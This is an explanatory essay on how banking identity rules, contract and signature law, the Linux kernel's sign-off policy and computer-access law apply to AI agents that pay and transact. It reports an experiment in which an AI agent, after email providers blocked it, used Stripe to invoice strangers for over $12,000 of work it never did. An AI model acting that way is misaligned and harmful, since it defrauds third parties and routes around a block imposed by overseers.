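Suppose a bank flags any payment over $1,000 and any account that makes more than 50 payments a day (both limits are invented). An agent that buys data at 26 cents a request, 400 times a day, spends only $104 but triggers the count limit every day. An analyst who sees the same harmless alert each morning will soon stop reading it. If the bank raises the count limit to 1,000, a launderer can send 1,000 payments of $9 and move $9,000 a day without breaching either limit. Criminals have always split large sums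 into small ones, but software makes this almost effortless. A limit on the daily total would catch this particular scheme, so the bank may need better thresholds more than it needs a way to recognise agents.

An agent's own history may also be a poor guide to its next payment. According to an April 2026 International Monetary Fund note, cited by Gordon (2026) in the Fortune report *'Know your agent'*, an agent can give different answers to the same prompt, whereas payment systems depend on predictable rules. If an operator changed the model behind its shopping agent, thousands of customers' spending could shift at once, and a bank might mistake this for thousands of stolen accounts.

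### An agent using its principal's account

Letting an agent pay from Ines's existing account doesn't violate the identification rule. The bank verified Ines's identity when she opened the account, and she remains its customer when the agent makes a payment. Even if she opens another account, the regulations don't treat her as a new customer, provided the bank still reasonably believes it knows who she is.

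An agent usually gets access to a bank through accounts that people set up for it. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the experimenters gave an agent a small iPhone app business to grow, along with a checking account holding $250 and a virtual Visa card loaded with $100. People had set up both the account and the card, so the agent could use them from the start.

The follow-up, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven agents $300 each and three days to make as much money as possible. One of them, running on the Qwen 3.8 model, sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then used the payments company Stripe to invoice strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. The experimenters voided the invoices at once. A victim who knows the legal identity behind a payments account knows whom to pursue, but this doesn't stop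 the agent from sending the invoice. The email providers' earlier block was based on email volume and didn't require anyone's legal name.

The harder question for the bank is whether the customer authorized the AI agent to act. Under FATF's interpretive note to Recommendation 10, firms should verify that any person claiming to act for a customer has the authority to do so, and should identify that person. This works for a company's bookkeeper or a daughter with power of attorney. Read literally, the provision doesn't cover an AI agent, which isn't a person, but its purpose plainly applies because something other than the customer is moving the customer's money.

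According to PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026), financial officials on opposite sides of the world raised the same two problems on 16 November 2026: how to keep institutions accountable for agents they deploy, and how an institution can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money. To establish that authority, the bank needs evidence of what the customer permitted, which a fresh passport check would not provide. A legal rule is also needed to decide who pays when there was no permission.

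### A company for the agent

If an agent can't be a customer but a company can, somebody could form a company to hold the agent's money. Suppose Ines registers a limited liability company, puts $2,000 into its bank account and lets her agent make every spending decision. The company has a registered name, an address and a taxpayer number, so it can satisfy the identification rule.

Ines is then the beneficial owner. She meets the ownership test because she holds 100% of the company, and the control test because she is responsible for managing it. She still meets both tests even if software makes the decisions and she hasn't looked at the account in months.

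The tests are harder to apply when ownership is spread out. If Ines and four friends hold 20% each, nobody reaches 25%, so the company has no one to name under the ownership test. It must still name one individual under the control test. If a trust owns the company, the US rule treats the trustee as the beneficial owner.

The extreme case is a company with no owners. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that, under some US company statutes, a founder could write an operating agreement that ties the company's actions to software and then withdraw. The software would then effectively control the company, which is a legal person. Other lawyers dispute that the statutes allow this. Under the uniform act on which many states base their law, a limited liability company generally dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member.

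Even if such a company survived, it would have trouble opening a bank account. The ownership test would identify nobody, and the control test requires an individual, which the agent isn't. An honest applicant would have to leave the space on the form blank, and a bank following the rule should then refuse the account. To avoid refusal, a dishonest applicant would hire a nominee, a person who lends a name but makes no decisions and gets none of the profit. Nominees are already a problem for KYC, and an agent that never needs to meet anyone could make them more useful, since the nominee would have nothing to do.

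A company can therefore give an agent a legal name to trade under, but it can't name the agent to the bank as the responsible party. The remaining weakness is that the human it names may know little about what the agent does, and neither test requires them to understand it.

### Paying without a bank account

Cryptocurrency lets an agent avoid the know-your-customer form altogether. A blockchain address requires only a pair of cryptographic keys, as Marino and Juels (2026) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, and one user can create many addresses. The secret key authorises payments, and the network does not require its holder to be identified. A wallet is the software or device that manages the keys. An agent can generate a pair in well under a second, and toolkits such as Coinbase's AgentKit let agents create wallets and send money from them.

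The payment protocol x402 builds on this. HTTP has long had a status code, 402, meaning "Payment Required", which websites hardly used. Hodge describes how x402 turns it into a working payment step:

1. The agent requests something from a server, such as a page of data.
2. The server answers with code 402 and a price.
3. The agent repeats the request and attaches a signed authorisation to pay.
4. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the authorisation, submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee.

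The signature proves that the payer controls the wallet's key, but it doesn't identify the person or company behind the wallet. No human approves the payment, so controls that rely on a confirmation screen or a review queue can't work. Some public registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but registration is voluntary, nobody verifies the claims, and most participants don't register.

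Identity checks still happen at the edges of the system. Marino and Juels point to exchanges, where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and custodial wallets, where a company holds the keys for its users. Regulators often require both to identify customers and monitor transactions. It is less clear whether these requirements apply to facilitators. They resemble payment companies, but according to Galaxy, a digital-asset firm, they never hold the funds or control the wallet's keys. A facilitator can therefore reasonably argue that it isn't transmitting money and doesn't have to perform the identity checks required of a money transmitter.

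An agent funded from Ines's account at a compliant exchange can be traced to her, but one that earns and spends cryptocurrency online may never face a KYC check. Marino and Juels add that users can choose exchanges that enforce KYC poorly, or send funds through mixers, which hide where money came from.

They also overstate the case when they write that nobody can freeze a blockchain account, because most x402 payments use a currency whose issuer can block individual addresses. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402's value settled in USDC, a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency pegged to an ordinary currency, here the dollar) issued by Circle. The GENIUS Act, a US law signed in July 2025, treats issuers of payment stablecoins as financial institutions under anti-money-laundering law. But an issuer deals directly only with those who buy coins from it or redeem them. Receiving USDC from another wallet doesn't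 make the recipient Circle's customer, so Circle may be able to stop a wallet's payments without knowing who owns it.

### How much agents are paying

Reports of x402's success usually cite the number of transactions. TRM Labs counted 198.9 million settlements worth about $52.7 million across three blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026. Visa's adjusted figures, for a period that also starts in May 2025, are 109.6 million transactions and about $15 million. The average payment was roughly 26 cents by TRM's figures and 14 cents by Visa's.

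An ordinary script can follow the same four steps as an AI agent and leave the same record, so neither total is a count of payments by agents. Hodge tried to separate the two, first by removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This cut the volume by about half, to $25.62 million. Hodge then applied a loose test and a strict one to the remainder. The loose test accepted payers that went through a facilitator, spent less than a dollar on average and paid varying amounts. The strict test also required months of such activity, plus either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller.

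Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining commerce appeared to come from AI agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over the period. The range depends on the assumption that agents shop around while scripts repeat one price. Hodge concedes that this may miss single-purpose agents, which pay the same service repeatedly. Even so, the true figure would have to be many times higher before these payments mattered much to anyone tracking dirty money. AI agents seem to be moving very little money through the gap in identity checks so far.

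### "Know your agent"

The proposed extension of KYC is called "know your agent". Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments group Ant, described it at a Fortune conference in September 2026 as three questions: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?"

Ayers would require a service to establish who and what an agent is, confirm what it may do and for whom, keep someone accountable for each action, and monitor its behaviour continuously. Ayers argues that all of this must rest on sound KYC, because an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as that of the person or organisation behind it.

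KYC rules already require banks to meet two of those requirements, identifying an accountable party and monitoring continuously. The new requirements are to identify the software and record the principal's permission. A bank could fully meet both and still have a false customer if someone used a synthetic face to open the account behind the agent.

Bian went further than Ayers and told the conference that firms need to know their agents "much more than you know your customers". This seems backwards for accountability, because a court can't fine the agent, but it makes more sense for predicting what an account will do. The same people were behind all seven of Bottleneck Labs' agents, yet one agent sent false invoices while another, running on Meta's Muse model, slept for more than 40 hours straight. A bank that knew only the customer could not have predicted the difference.

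Much of the push comes from companies with a commercial interest in it. Sumsub, a verification vendor like Ayers's Socure, added a module to its know-your-agent product in October 2026 to make agents easier to control (IT Finanzmagazin, *Sumsub KYA Update soll KI-Agenten kontrollierbarer machen*, 2026). *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports that Visa, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit Kinexys and the business-payments firms BILL and Billtrust are running pilots. These companies also bear some of the losses when payments go wrong, so their concern isn't only marketing.

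Regulators had made less progress by late 2026. The most direct official involvement is in Singapore, where the central bank convenes an industry platform called BuildFin.ai. Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced in September that they are using the platform to develop a framework that would let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise one another's trusted agents. This collaboration on common standards places no legal duty on banks.

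Neither of two recent documents from US bank regulators requires a bank to identify an AI agent acting for a customer. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners, on 4 November 2026. It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general and covers AI that banks themselves use, in areas such as payments and fraud detection. The framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Earlier guidance, issued jointly by the OCC and the Federal Reserve in April, covered the risks of banks' models but excluded agentic AI, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out.

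Banks must already update customer information where the risk justifies it, so even without a new rule, a bank could begin by asking a business customer which software can move its money, who runs that software and which employee can switch it off.

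## Consent and responsibility: signatures

Knowing who owns an account doesn't show whether that person agreed to a particular transaction. Signatures have traditionally served as legal evidence of agreement. A signature identifies the signer and shows that they intended to be bound, so the other party knows whom to hold to the agreement.

A cryptographic signature shows only that someone or something used a particular secret key on particular data, and that nobody has altered the data since. When Ines signs in to her bank with a passkey, her device produces a cryptographic signature, but she hasn't agreed to buy or pay for anything.

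The main US rules on electronic contracts come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for state legislatures. According to its official comments, a person may use a private key "solely as an access device with no intention to sign". A signature also need not involve cryptography, so a name typed in an email or a voice on an answering machine can count if the person intended to sign.

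An AI agent can hold a key and click "I agree", but a signature also requires intent. UETA defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record", and its definition of "person" includes companies but not software.

### What the statutes allow

UETA treats the software as a tool. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that initiates an action or responds to a message without an individual reviewing it. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or what terms resulted. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* repeats the model wording almost exactly.

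Section 9 attributes a signature to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments treat the acts of a person's software as the person's own. One of their examples is a computer that sends a purchase order in its owner's name when stock runs low. Under the Act, a contract can't be challenged just because no human looked at it, but it can still be challenged on any other ground.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. Its definition of an electronic agent, which OpenJurist reproduces, covers programs that act without review by an individual "at the time of the action or response", so a program still qualifies if a person set it up beforehand. Section 101(h) stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish, a vendor of web agents, points out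 that the statute doesn't define what makes an action attributable. Courts have to find the test elsewhere, mostly in state law.

EU law separates people from companies more sharply. Under the eIDAS regulation of 2014, only a natural person can be a signatory. A company uses an electronic seal, which shows that a document came from the company and hasn't been changed since. A qualified signature, the strongest kind, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, whereas a qualified seal creates only a presumption that the document is unaltered and came from the company.

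Signatures and seals also differ in how much control their owners must have over them. For anything above the simplest kind of signature, the signatory must be able to keep the means of signing under their sole control. For the equivalent seal, the company needs control, but not sole control. A company can therefore let software seal ten thousand invoices overnight, while a person who lets an agent use their qualified signature would have trouble arguing that they alone controlled it. This rarely matters for everyday purchases, most of which don't need a particular kind of signature.

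### Rules written for fixed programs

UETA's drafters assumed that an electronic agent acts only within its preset programming. In their standard example, a carmaker's computer orders parts from a supplier's computer. Nobody reviews the order, but somebody at the carmaker chose the conditions that trigger it. That makes it easy to accept the drafters' comment that, in such cases, "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine".

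The drafters did foresee something closer to today's agents. In the comments, they called it conceivable that, within the act's useful life, software would learn from experience and "act autonomously, and not just automatically". They wrote no separate rule for this and left the courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

With an AI agent, it is harder to say whose intention the terms express. A developer trained the model, an operator wrote its standing instructions, and the principal typed one sentence. Possibly none of them thought about the terms the agent accepted. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* similarly argues that assent is harder to locate when it is spread across settings and permissions.

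The UN's trade law commission adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislatures the following year (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force until a country enacts it. It covers systems that operate "in a deterministic or non-deterministic manner", which includes software that may respond differently to the same request. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, and a court can't refuse to attribute it solely because the outcome was unexpected.

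The guide suggests identifying that person by looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not have known about the individual steps.

Attribution still works when an agent accepts terms that nobody foresaw, because the rule only has to assign the action to a person rather than to the software. UNCITRAL states explicitly that attribution is separate from liability. Unforeseen terms are a bigger problem for the parts of contract law that depend on what a party knew or intended. The working group considered a rule for inferring a person's state of mind from how a system was designed and used, but left the question to judges.

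In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on contracts made by trading software. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, the software had sold coins at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The majority considered what the programmer had known and believed, found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, and held that the exchange had no right to cancel. That approach suits a fixed program, whose author decided in advance how it would respond to each price, but it helps much less if the author never considered the terms.

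### A $50 renewal that became an $1,800 contract

Suppose Ines pays $50 a month for an online service and can cancel at any time. When the vendor asks her to renew, she tells her agent to do it. The renewal page offers a monthly plan and a three-year plan at the same rate. The agent selects three years, ticks the box and confirms.

Ines now has a contract for 36 payments of $50, or $1,800. Her bank statement looks the same as before, so she discovers the contract only when she tries to cancel after five payments. She has paid $250, and the vendor wants the remaining $1,550.

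A US court would probably attribute the agent's click to Ines because she chose the agent, gave it access to her account and sent it to this vendor. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* likewise interprets UETA as suggesting that a consumer purchase by an AI agent can be valid. Under the UN model law, Ines could argue that she didn't use the agent "for that purpose" because she used it to renew for a month. That argument looks weak because she deployed the agent and received the service.

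If Ines had sent a human assistant, the vendor would also have to show that the assistant had authority. An assistant told to renew a monthly plan has no actual authority to sign for three years, so the vendor would have to rely on apparent authority. According to FindLaw's *Legal Issues in Contracting on the Internet*, this arises when someone's conduct makes it reasonable for a third person to believe that the agent is acting on their behalf. Ines's conduct was handing over her login, but the vendor formed no belief about an agent's authority because it saw a click from her account and thought it was dealing with her.

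A court might not consider authority at all. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. On that view, Ines may be more strictly bound by software that exceeds its instructions than by a person who does the same, since a court wouldn't ask whether a tool had permission. That seems hard to justify when the tool can misinterpret an instruction. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* lists whose authority an agent acted on as an open question. Ines's position would be much better if the agent had identified itself and shown the vendor a one-month limit.

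Her next argument is mistake. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which UETA's comments refer to, a party can sometimes escape a contract if only that party was mistaken about a basic assumption. The mistake must have a material effect on the exchange, and the party must not bear the risk of it. In addition, either enforcement must be unconscionable, or the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

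The effect is large, since Ines agreed to 36 times the commitment she expected. The vendor will reply that she took the risk by letting software choose, and that plenty of customers buy three-year plans. Her best evidence is that the longer plan has no discount. Customers give up the right to cancel and get little beyond protection from price rises, so few people who understood the choice would take it. If the vendor's records show that almost everyone who accepts the plan is using an agent, the vendor will struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect a mistake.

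Section 10 of UETA also gives people a right to correct errors, but it probably won't help Ines. An individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's software can undo the transaction if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also give prompt notice, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. The comments limit this right to human errors and leave an electronic agent's errors to the general law of mistake. Ines has also used the service for five months, so she has probably benefited from it.

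A vendor can avoid this rule by adding a confirmation screen. The screen is a fair safeguard for a person, who may notice the words "36 months" on a second look, but an agent that has already decided on the three-year plan may confirm it anyway.

Ines would probably lose against the vendor, though the questions of authority and mistake are both unsettled. In the EU, consumers usually have 14 days to withdraw from a contract made online, which would have solved the problem if her agent had reported the new terms straight away. She might also have a claim against the agent's operator. UNCITRAL's model law preserves such claims but doesn't create them, so the outcome would depend largely on the operator's terms and on consumer law. Few people would hire a lawyer over $1,550, and courts may take a long time to clarify the rules.

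### Proposals for unexpected terms

UNCITRAL offers countries an optional provision, article 8, for cases like this. It would stop the vendor from relying on the agent's action if Ines could not reasonably have expected it and the vendor knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. Accepting a price of $180,000 for the same service would easily meet both conditions. At $1,800, the second condition raises the same problem as the law of mistake, because the contract looks fairly ordinary to the vendor. Article 8 is optional partly because its drafters feared that a special rule could interfere with countries' existing contract law.

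The European Law Institute (ELI), an association that works on law reform, adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. They cover both the contract under which a consumer gets the assistant and the contracts the assistant makes, so they apply to the operator in a way that the UN model law does not. The European Commission has been considering its own response. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*, reported that its options included incorporating the UN model law into EU law and issuing non-binding recommendations or voluntary contract terms.

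Businesses that trade with each other regularly don't have to wait for legislation. ELI and UNCITRAL are developing terms that two companies could put in a framework contract, or that a platform could impose on its business users. A working draft of May 2026, which ELI has not yet adopted, offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome" (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*). If Ines were a business with such a contract, her renewal might be treated differently under each definition.

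| An outcome is unexpected if it... | The three-year renewal |
|---|---|
| falls outside the uses or parameters written into the contract | Unexpected, if the contract lets agents renew only month by month |
| was not reasonable for the parties to expect, given the system and its permitted uses | Probably expected, if three-year renewals are common in the trade |
| deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set | Depends on what Ines told the agent and how she set its limits |

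Under the last definition, the renewal might not have counted as a deviation if Ines had capped the agent at $50 per payment, because each of the 36 payments would have been within the cap. To make the renewal a deviation, she would have needed a limit on the total commitment or the length of the contract.

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner also let the parties list which systems may make contracts. In one version, a company that uses an unlisted system is still bound by what the system does and must compensate the other side for any resulting losses. It can also lose the right to argue that the outcome was unexpected. This gives both companies a reason to keep the list current, particularly if an operator replaces the model behind an agent.

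### Acts that need a person's own assurance

The vendor in Ines's case wants to be paid and doesn't much care who clicked. For some other acts, the law or an institution requires a particular person to vouch for something.

Section 11 of UETA allows electronic notarisation, but it only removes the need for paper and a stamp. In one example from the section's comments, a notary must be in the room with the buyer to check the buyer's identity. In another, a court clerk administers an oath in person before the buyer signs a statement about defective goods. Most US states now also allow notaries to work by video, so notaries face the same problem with deepfakes as banks. An agent can draft the sworn statement, but it can't take the oath or face a perjury charge if the statement is false.

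In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign every pleading and motion. By presenting the document, the signer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one lawyer had used ChatGPT for research, and another signed a filing that cited nonexistent court decisions. The judge saw nothing inherently wrong with using AI for help, but he ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 because the rules made the lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they filed.

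The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a similar rule for code. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to each patch (a proposed change) to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. According to *Sign your work*, they are vouching that they wrote the patch or are entitled to submit it as open source. A contributor can therefore sign for code that someone else wrote.

Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents must not add the Signed-off-by line to a patch, because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. An assistant that finds and fixes a bug must leave the result for a person to review and must never send anything itself.

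When the document first appeared, with Linux 7.0, it also asked for an "Assisted-by" tag on patches that AI had helped to write. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces both requirements to a meeting in late 2025 where maintainers treated human accountability as non-negotiable. The tag's format was "Assisted-by: LLM", followed by any specialised analysis tools. Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that the maintainers decided to drop the tag in October 2026, and the current document no longer mentions it.

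The maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report from the Linux news site LWN that they suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, rather than in the permanent change record. LPAR objects that this will make it hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a defect. That is a loss for anyone studying the quality of AI code, but the sign-off still identifies the person to ask. Posch notes that the project also uses several AI models to review each patch. Software can therefore now write and review a kernel patch, but it can't certify one.

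The usual argument for such a rule is that a certificate is only useful if signing a false one carries a penalty. Suppose that a proper review of a patch takes $60 worth of a contributor's time, that one unreviewed patch in twenty is bad, and that maintainers trace half of the bad ones to a careless signer (all invented figures). The chance of being caught after signing without a review is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. The threat of a penalty makes the review worthwhile only if the signer would lose the equivalent of more than $60 ÷ 0.025, or $2,400. For most contributors, the penalty would be a loss of reputation or of the ability to contribute.

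An agent has no money or career to lose, so the threat of a penalty for a false signature gives it no reason to check what it signs. It may still check more thoroughly than a tired human would, because its operator built it to, but its signature would add no assurance beyond that checking.

The incentive has limits for humans too. A contributor can test AI-generated code for bugs but can't easily tell whether the model has reproduced somebody's copyrighted work. The threat of a penalty may make that contributor more cautious about signing, but it doesn't give them the knowledge the certificate implies.

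The sanction argument also doesn't show that the signer must be human, because a company can be punished as well. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, has an agreement in which companies vouch for their right to contribute code. In 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there submitted deliberately flawed patches. The kernel project's claim that only humans can "legally" certify is therefore better understood as its own policy than as a general statement about the law.

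In 1989, the US Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* that Rule 11 allowed a penalty only against the individual lawyer who signed, not against the law firm. A 1993 amendment made firms normally share responsibility for their lawyers' violations, but the rule still requires an individual lawyer's signature.

A human signer is worth keeping even when a company can pay, partly because a person can be questioned about what the company knows. A company that has to testify in a US federal lawsuit, for example, chooses a person to answer for it under oath. Another reason is that some penalties work only on people. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed US company must personally certify its financial reports, and either can go to prison for up to 20 years for wilfully certifying a false one.

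A company may also have little to lose. The one Ines set up for her agent could lose at most the $2,000 she put into it, which is less than the $2,400 penalty needed to make one careful review worthwhile. A kernel maintainer would therefore have good reason to want Ines's own name on the patch.

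## Account holders: terms of service and computer-access law

Most websites attach responsibility to an account rather than asking anyone to certify anything. A contract, usually called the terms of service, sets out who may hold the account and how they may use it.

Those terms tend to assume one human per account. Facebook, for example, requires members to use their everyday name, keep a single account and not share their password. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, allows each person or company one free account and forbids people to share a login. eBay lets one person hold several accounts but not transfer one to somebody else without its consent. Amazon's Conditions of Use make customers responsible for keeping their password confidential and for whatever happens under their account.

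Many terms also restrict automated access. For years these clauses mainly targeted robots that copied listings. In February 2026 eBay rewrote its clause to name "buy-for-me" agents, bots driven by large language models, and any process that tries to place an order without human review, all of which need its permission in advance. An agent that fills the basket but leaves the last click to Ines probably still needs permission as a bot driven by a language model, even though she reviews the order.

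The password clauses are hard to apply to agents. If Ines types her Amazon password into a browser that runs on an agent operator's servers, she may have shared it with the operator, even though no second person is shopping on her account. If the agent works in her own browser, where she is already logged in, software is using her account but nobody else has received the password.

GitHub's terms require a human to create each account and prohibit bots from registering themselves. But a person can set up a machine account, used only for automated tasks, by accepting the terms on its behalf, giving a valid email address and taking responsibility for what it does. The owner remains responsible even if several people direct the machine. GitHub therefore needs a human to enter the contract but not to operate the account afterwards. This arrangement is older than today's AI agents and gives the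 software no legal status of its own.

GitHub can allow automated use more easily than most companies because programmers have long used scripts to test and publish code. A shop that earns money from what customers see before they check out has less reason to welcome software that skips that material.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute over Perplexity's Comet browser produced the first federal appeals court ruling on how US computer-access law applies to AI agents. Comet runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes what happens when a user sends the Assistant shopping:

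1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with the user's instructions.
3. Perplexity's servers choose the next step and send it back.
4. The Assistant carries out that step in the browser, which makes any further request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers steer the shopping, but on this description they never contact Amazon's servers themselves.

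According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to identify the Comet Assistant in its User-Agent string. Identification would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. Its complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) wrote on Amazon's behalf that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently".

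Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon argued that a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful, and Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

The lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. The CFAA carries criminal penalties but also lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, thereby obtained information from a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

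On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a case about a company that used Facebook members' accounts with their consent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that once Facebook had objected, the company also needed Facebook's permission. By that reasoning, Amazon can turn an agent away even if Ines has agreed to let it into her account.

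Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agents out of Amazon's systems and not to open or use Amazon accounts to get them in. She also ordered it to destroy any Amazon data the agents had already collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover losses the order might cause (PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*). The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it the same month (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

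At the appeal hearing, the judges looked for a comparison. Judge Eric Tung said one way to frame the facts was that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Reuters reported both remarks in an article carried by Stockopedia.

The three judges vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. They held that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

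The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did, and that Amazon now relies on contract law. The appeal depended largely on what those servers did, so Amazon may be able to reopen the question it lost if it can prove that they behaved differently from what Perplexity told the court.

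### The ruling, premise by premise

The court reasoned, roughly, that the CFAA applies to persons who enter a protected computer, because it punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses one. In the court's view, the Assistant is a tool that the user directs, and the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not access it.

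The court took its meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where the Supreme Court described it as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. The statutory definition that the court cited extends "whoever" to companies as well as individuals (reproduced in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so a company like Perplexity can break this law.

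The judges wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it currently is. A more capable agent would presumably be a tool too, since capability doesn't confer legal personhood. But calling the agent a tool doesn't establish who was using it, any more than calling the lockpick in Amazon's complaint a tool establishes who was holding it.

Whether Perplexity or its users enter Amazon's servers therefore depends on who directs the tool and whose computer communicates with those servers. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they sent the Assistant instructions for navigating the store. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at the checkout. The court accepted that Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, but held that those activities "by themselves"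 did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

It distinguished two earlier cases on similar grounds. In *Power Ventures*, the company's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook, and the court had assumed without discussion that this was access. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial court considered a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users. Ropes & Gray notes that the Assistant does more than that extension, but the developer's servers did not communicate directly with the platform in either case.

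Suppose Ines tells an agent to keep her kitchen stocked and gives it her Amazon login. The agent runs on its operator's servers. Three weeks later, at two in the morning, it notices that she is probably out of coffee filters, decides that Amazon is the best place to buy them, logs in and orders some. The ruling's premises fit this case less well than they fit Comet.

| | Comet's Assistant | Remote agent sent to Amazon for one item | Remote agent that keeps the kitchen stocked |
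|---|---|---|---|
| Is the agent a tool? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the user choose to visit Amazon? | Yes | Yes | No, only the goal |
| Does the user's computer contact Amazon? | Yes | No | No |
| Who accesses Amazon? | The user | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The middle column already describes real products. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) points out that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent works on its own virtual computer, and concludes that the location of the software is a poor long-term test. If Ines told both ChatGPT Agent and Comet to buy the same kettle from Amazon, it would be odd if only one of the two companies had broken into Amazon's computers.

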